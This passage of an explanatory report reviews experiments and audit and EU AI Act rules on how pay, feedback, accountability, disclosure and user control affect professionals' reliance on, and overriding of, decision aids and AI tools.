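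In August 2026, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky of Clemson University registered a trial that comes closer to the original question, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. They planned to recruit 400 people to count objects in images with and without advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. A right answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Following the AI every time would earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per task, respectively, so it is profitable under every penalty.

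The software records whether participants look at the AI's answer and whether they click a button to enter it. The researchers also pay participants for accurately estimating how often the AI is right and ask them how well they did themselves. If heavier penalties push people away from the AI, these measures could show whether they underrated it, overrated themselves or stopped looking at its answers. Every group faces a penalty, so the trial can show the effect of harsher penalties but not of introducing one. The researchers scheduled it to end on 7 October 2026, and the registry entry, last updated in September, contains no results.

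## Rules on pay, feedback and justification that keep users to an accurate aid

Pay, feedback and review are unavoidable in professional work, but firms can choose which results to reward, what to tell people about their past performance and when to ask for reasons. Experiments have tested some of these choices, along with changes to the aid itself. Most measured how closely users followed the aid. Fewer also measured accuracy, and in at least one of those, users relied on the aid more but became less accurate.

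### Pay and feedback

The simplest arrangement is flat pay with a plain warning. According to Hayes, the honours experiment had 226 students, and the best performers were those who were warned about abandoning the formula and those who earned nothing for accuracy. Students who had the warning and no pay for accuracy also switched strategies less often than the others.

Flat pay has a drawback, because when they worked without a formula, Ashton's auditors got nearly one more rating right if offered a prize. A firm could pay for performance on unaided work and pay a flat rate where it has a proven formula, if it can separate the two kinds of work. Otherwise, it should start by dropping the schemes that make it worthwhile to depart from the aid, namely prizes for a few winners and penalties for only one kind of error.

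The evidence on feedback is more mixed than the 1986 result suggests. In a 1995 study by Davis and Kottemann, 157 MBA students used a quantitative rule to set production and workforce levels over several periods. They underrated the rule and performed worse as a result, and outcome feedback reduced both problems. Describing the rule to students also improved their use of it and their results, but made little difference to those who had feedback.

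Feedback can also reduce how much people overrate a tool. A year earlier, the same two researchers gave managers and MBA students a program for testing "what if" scenarios. The program did not improve the managers' plans, but they overrated it even after seeing their results. In a second experiment, feedback did reduce the overrating.

Feedback may have helped planners because it showed them the cost of their own bad plans when they departed from a good rule, and harmed students predicting honours because it showed them each of the formula's misses. If so, a firm should show people a running comparison of their overrides with the aid's answers to the same cases, and avoid announcing each of the aid's misses as it happens.

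Such a comparison needs many cases. Suppose a user's overrides are right 30% of the time in a two-answer task, where 50% would break even. Detecting that shortfall with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 47 overrides, so someone who overrides one prediction in five would have to judge about 235 cases. Few auditors will see that many clients whose true condition later becomes known. A firm would therefore have to pool the records of many staff, and no individual could be sure that the pooled figure applied to them.

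### Judging the process or the outcome

Under outcome accountability, people answer for whether their judgment was right, and under process accountability, for how they reached it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in 1996. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental work that has mostly emphasised the benefits of process accountability.

Judging the process seems especially justified when a user has a good aid, because the manager will see that following the formula was the best available procedure every time. A manager who judges outcomes will ask about each case that went wrong, and "the formula was wrong" may sound like an excuse.

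The experiments give this argument only partial support. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. Process accountability consistently improved judgments in simple tasks, where each cue adds separately to the answer. It had no such advantage in configural tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on another. The researchers think process accountability improves people's analysis of what each cue is worth, which is of little use when the cues interact.

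Fraud may well be configural, meaning that the risk depends on how its causes combine. Loebbecke and colleagues modelled it in 1989 as a function of opportunity, motive and the ethical values that let managers excuse what they do. If fraud requires all three, a client with strong motives and wide opportunity but scrupulous managers is low-risk, but a checklist that adds up warning signs would give it two-thirds of the maximum score.

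De Langhe and colleagues found analytical effort useful for participants who judged without an aid. An aided user probably needs this kind of effort least, because a formula already weighs the cues one by one, but their study did not test this.

Later experiments weaken the case further. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports experiments that found no effect on either. It is therefore uncertain whether asking people to justify their process helps, even when they have no aid.

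Most accountability systems outside the laboratory combine process and outcome accountability, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. The chapter criticises the experiments for ignoring what a form of accountability signals to employees about how their evaluators see them. An experienced auditor may take a rule to follow the procedure as a sign of distrust, and feeling distrusted is one of the motives for overriding an aid.

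The effect of requiring justification also depends on who hears it. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers that simulated a meeting about advertising copy, describes "policy bolstering", in which people who have to justify themselves favour the decision method their own group prefers. At an advertising agency, the research department would favour analysis and the creative department would favour personal judgment. By the same logic, having to justify their decisions would push auditors towards the aid if their partner trusts statistics and away from it if their partner prizes experience.

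A reviewer who wants independent answers from the aid and the auditor should not share an opinion until both have answered. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors valued a client's business unit for a goodwill impairment test, which checks whether an acquired business is still worth the amount recorded in the accounts. Auditors who thought their tool was more sophisticated leaned further toward the answer they believed their supervisor wanted. They may have felt that the tool made any conclusion look better supported.

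### Reasons only for departures

A narrower rule requires users to give reasons only when they depart from the aid. Grant Thornton, for example, required a memo for departures from a recommended sample size.

A simple model shows what the rule can filter out. Let *γ* be the value to the user of a right answer, *c* the cost of writing the memo and *p* the user's own estimate of the chance that the override is right. In a two-answer task, overriding is worthwhile to the user when

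*p* > ½ + *c* / (2*γ*)

If writing the memo takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a right answer, a user gains by overriding the aid only when more than 55% sure of being right. The memo therefore deters weak hunches but not confident mistakes. In Sieck and Arkes's jury task, students without feedback wrongly believed they were right in 61% of their disagreements with the equation, so they would have written the memo. Doubling the effort would raise the threshold only to 60%, which they would still have passed. A memo burdensome enough to stop them would also stop an equally confident user who had a good reason to override.

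The rule probably has another benefit that the model leaves out. Many of those students contradicted the equation without ever looking at it. A form requiring users to explain why their answer differs can appear only after the software has compared the two answers, so users learn that they differ, and that alone would make some unwitting departures deliberate.

Requiring a memo for each departure from the aid also gives users an incentive to hide departures. Farewell's auditors could change an input until the formula gave the sample size they wanted, without having to write a memo. A rule on departures therefore has to cover changes to inputs and require a log of what the user first entered.

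### Showing the aid's track record

Telling people how accurate an aid is can make them less willing to use it. In the first of two experiments by Kaplan, Reneau and Whitecotton (2001), 91 auditors predicted bond ratings with a mechanical model, and Hayes reports that they relied on it less when the researchers disclosed its predictive ability. Auditors who tended to attribute events to outside forces (an external locus of control) relied on the model more than those who attributed events to their own actions.

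Disclosure had the opposite effect in the honours experiment, where students who heard that the formula beat personal judgment followed it more. But they were told how the formula compared with a person, whereas users given only an accuracy figure may compare it with perfection or with what they imagine they could do. Kaplan's result also doesn't show whether the auditors were wrong to rely less on the model, because that depends on how good the model was, which Hayes does not report.

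Aghazadeh and colleagues found that showing managers an adviser's high but imperfect accuracy rate did less to increase their reliance on an algorithm than on a human adviser. The gap was larger for decisions about what to report to outsiders, where managers feel more pressure to justify themselves. People may forgive an expert's errors more easily than a program's, or they may find an expert easier to cite as justification. A firm that publishes an aid's error rate should show it beside the error rate of unaided staff on the same cases.

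### Involving users and explaining the output

Users rely more on an aid they helped to build. Whitecotton and Butler (1998) let some of 112 students choose the information that went into a bond-rating aid and gave others the best version ready-made. Those who chose relied more on the aid's advice, but predictive accuracy fell with user input. In Kaplan's second experiment, 61 master's students also relied more on an aid when they had been involved in developing it, though the size of the effect depended on their locus of control.

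Involving users in building an aid improves their decisions only if it prevents enough overrides to make up for the aid's lower accuracy. Suppose a task has two possible answers, an optimal aid is right 75% of the time, a user-built aid is right 68% of the time, and users can't tell good advice from bad. Users who override the user-built aid in 10% of cases are right about 64% of the time. If they would override the optimal aid in 30% of cases, they would be right 60% of the time with it, so involvement helps. If they would override it in only 20% of cases, they would be right 65% of the time, so involvement does slight harm. The researchers would need to report override rates and accuracy together for a firm to know which situation applies to it.

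Ownership also affects what auditors do with a warning. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026), in *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, studied data analytic tests, programs that check whether a company's figures look plausible. In their experiment, the test showed that all but one section of the sales data matched the company's finances and industry trends. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, the researchers told some of the 173 practitioners that they had developed the test and others that they had inherited it. Of those told they had developed it, 54% said the warning needed more work and took it to their boss or the client's management, compared with 26% of those told they had inherited it.

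A third group inherited the test with a memo on how its developers had built it, and 34% of them followed up. In the release from NC State (2025), Brazel calls this "substantially better" than inheriting the test without a memo. But the gap is 8 percentage points, which is less than one standard error with about 58 people in each group, so a simple comparison of the two percentages can't rule out chance. The gap between those who developed the test and those who inherited it is more than three standard errors. Li and colleagues attribute both effects to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own, and report in their abstract that the memo reduced the harm of inheriting the test. The memo costs little enough to adopt on weak evidence, but a firm should not expect it to replace involvement in developing the test.

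Users also rely more on an aid that explains itself. The expert system that did best in Eining and colleagues' fraud experiment asked its users questions and built up to a conclusion, and Hayes reports that auditors who used it also made more consistent decisions about what to do next. The researchers credited the dialogue for these results because it led auditors to rely on the output. But the system differed from the checklist and the statistical model in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the dialogue's effect.

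In a 1995 study by Ye and Johnson, 20 auditors believed an expert system's conclusions more strongly when it explained them, and they asked for justifications more often than any other type of explanation. Explanations seem to be better at persuading users than at teaching them. Eining and Dorr found in 1991 that an explanation facility did not affect what students learned about internal controls, and Moffitt found much the same for production scheduling in 1994. Stronger belief without better understanding helps users only when the aid is right.

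How auditors see their own skills can affect how much weight they give to advice based on AI. Gies College of Business describes two experiments in which auditors wrote about their strongest or weakest professional skill just before an audit case. In the case, a valuation specialist objected to the client management's aggressive discount rate, the figure that converts future income into today's value. According to the researchers' account for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the specialist always reached the same conclusion, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills, often digital ones, gave less weight to the advice when it relied more on AI. Those who had written about their strengths gave this AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group, who had written about their commute.

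The exercise takes minutes, and it suggests that some distrust of AI is unease about one's own skills. But the specialist was right in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether confident auditors would also have accepted bad advice.

### Letting users adjust the answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid participants for accuracy and had them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. More of them chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference, so they seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it.

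If users may adjust an algorithm's forecast only slightly, their adjustments can add little error. Suppose the algorithm's typical error is 10 points and users may move its forecast by at most 2. Adjustments unrelated to the algorithm's errors can then raise the typical error to no more than about 10.2 (the square root of 100 + 4). With a limit of 10 points, the typical error could reach 14.1. The method works for quantities such as a loan loss or a sample size, but not for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a client will survive the year, because those answers can't be adjusted slightly.

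Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024), in *Control issues*, studied how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI in the setting of fair value estimates. Giving users control over inputs calls for caution, partly because they can work backwards through a sampling formula. Control may also make users overconfident. In a 1994 study of 26 MBA students, Kottemann and colleagues let only some of them run "what if" scenarios. Those students thought they were more capable and more successful than the rest, but their results were no better. People who feel in control of a tool may therefore trust it more without using it any better.

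### Combining the two answers by rule

A firm can also use a fixed rule to combine the user's independent answer with the aid's. The user's knowledge still counts, but nobody decides case by case how much weight it gets. Whitecotton, Sanders and Norris studied combinations of human intuition and mechanical aids in 1998.

For numerical answers the gain depends on two quantities, the size of the user's errors relative to the aid's and the correlation between them. Let *k* be the user's typical error divided by the aid's, and *ρ* the correlation. If neither has a systematic bias, the weight on the aid that minimises the combined error is

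*w* = (*k*² − *ρk*) / (1 + *k*² − 2*ρk*)

and the remaining 1 − *w* goes to the user. The table gives the error of the combination as a percentage of the aid's own, so anything below 100 is an improvement.

| User's typical error, relative to the aid's | Correlation of errors | Error of a plain average | Best weight on the aid | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 71 | 50% | 71 |
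| Same | 0.5 | 87 | 50% | 87 |
| 1.5 times | 0 | 90 | 69% | 83 |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 109 | 86% | 98 |
| Twice | 0 | 112 | 80% | 89 |
| Twice | 0.5 | 132 | 100% | 100 |

Averaging the user's answer equally with the aid's helps when the user is nearly as accurate as the aid or makes quite different mistakes. In the last row, the user's answer should get no weight. Greiner's apartment experiment was close to that case, so an equal average would have lost much of the algorithm's advantage.

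Users and aids often work from the same financial statements, which raises the correlation. Combining their estimates therefore helps most when the user has seen other evidence, such as the client's factory, and commits to an estimate before seeing the aid's.

For yes-or-no answers, which can't be averaged, a firm can use the answer of whichever has the better record, the user or the aid. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time, and the user has been right 80% of the time when "very sure" and 55% otherwise. The firm would then take the user's answer only when the user is very sure. If the user's and the aid's errors are independent, a very sure user who disagrees with the aid will be right 63% of the time. The rule fails if "very sure" doesn't predict accuracy, as with the students in the jury task, so the firm has to check past answers before adopting it.

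### The danger of following a faulty aid

Any measure that discourages overrides also makes staff less likely to correct the aid's mistakes. In Glover and colleagues' tax experiment with 44 students, those given an incomplete worksheet followed it even when it was badly wrong, and they learned less about the task than those without it. This overreliance gets worse over time, because staff who never learn the task can't recognise when the aid fails.

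Hayes argues that auditors are less likely than students to rely too much on an aid, because auditors have a professional code and face greater consequences for error. Swinney's 1999 study is evidence against this. In it, 29 auditors used an expert system to evaluate a lender's loan loss reserves, the money set aside for loans that borrowers will not repay. They relied too much on the system's output, and more so when it was negative than when it was positive. Part of that may have been prudence, because an auditor who wrongly accepts bad news about a client usually loses less than one who wrongly accepts good news. With so few auditors, the study gives little idea of how common the problem is.

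The wish to save effort is another cause. In experiments on choosing an apartment, Todd and Benbasat found that people used a decision support system to think less, not to consider more information. This is a problem only when the system leaves out something that matters.

In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found little skepticism toward a data analytic tool's warnings when its rate of false positives was higher. Skepticism here means taking a warning seriously as a possible sign of misstatement. Where a missed fraud costs hundreds of times as much as a wasted check, warnings are worth checking even when nine in ten are false, though auditors who have chased many false alarms have some reason to relax.

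A firm can test for blind reliance by planting a few cases in which the aid is known to be wrong and counting how many staff object. The planted errors should resemble the aid's real ones, or staff will learn to catch only the artificial kind.

### When departing is right

Overriding the aid is right when the user has good reason to think its answer is probably wrong in this case, or likely enough to be wrong to matter given the consequences. The clearest reason is information the aid lacks, as with Meehl's cinema-goer and his broken leg, or the retail merchants who had information about new products that the forecast lacked. Before accepting such a reason, a firm can require that the fact be absent from the aid's inputs, that the user be able to write it down, and that it usually change the outcome in similar cases. "The managers seemed evasive" may meet the first requirement but not the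 third.

A changed environment is harder to detect from a single case. If an aid is normally right 80% of the time, it would miss five or more of ten cases by chance only about 3% of the time, so that many misses justifies suspending the aid, not merely overriding it. But frauds and bankruptcies can take years to surface, and by then the warning comes too late. A firm has to instead compare its clients with those the aid was built on, and treat the aid's answers as doubtful for any client unlike them.

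Auditors already seem to allow for change. In a study that Gies College of Business reported in November 2025, they relied more on algorithms that keep learning than on static ones when tasks were hard to predict. The preference is reasonable, but a learning algorithm's past accuracy is a less reliable guide to its present accuracy, because the algorithm has changed.

The remaining reason to override an aid is that nobody has shown it to be accurate. A vendor whose aid gets 16 of 20 trials right can claim 80% accuracy, but the true figure could easily be from 58% to 92%. If it is 58%, a user who is right 65% of the time would do worse by following the aid. Until a firm has tested the aid on its own cases, staff should record their own answer first and treat the aid's as a second opinion. The rules against overriding should apply only to aids that have passed that test.

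### What current rules ask of professionals

Audit standards already require auditors to document their reasons, and they require more when an auditor overrides a tool than when the auditor follows it. Under International Standard on Auditing 230, the audit file must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions on significant matters. This applies even when the auditor accepts a tool's result. If the auditor finds information inconsistent with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must also show how the auditor dealt with the inconsistency. A tool's contrary answer would normally count as inconsistent information. The American standard on audit documentation likewise requires auditors to keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions.

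The standards therefore come close to requiring reasons only when users depart from the aid's answer, though they also require some documentation for every answer. This is a sensible balance when the aid is accurate, but when it is inaccurate, the wrong answer is easier to file than the right one.

Professional bodies' advice on AI leans toward checking the tool's output. CCAB's *AI in audit evidence collection*, a case study from the UK and Irish accountancy bodies, recommends that experienced auditors review and approve all AI-generated risk assessments before anyone acts on them. It also recommends combining AI-directed testing with traditional risk-based testing and setting specific documentation requirements, so that automation does not erode auditors' understanding of the client. These recommendations are not binding. Because every assessment needs approval, reviewers must take responsibility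 for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing. Traditional testing gives them independent evidence on which to base that decision.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Once the duties for those systems apply, the people who oversee one must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article does not require them to give reasons for departing from the output or for following it, and it has no matching provision about people who override a system that is better than they are.

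Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation must provide this explanation whether or not its staff followed the system. The Act's high-risk list includes tools for recruiting staff and for scoring individuals' creditworthiness, so the duty would apply when a hiring manager overrules a test. The list does not include the audit of company accounts, where the duty to give reasons still comes from the auditing standards.
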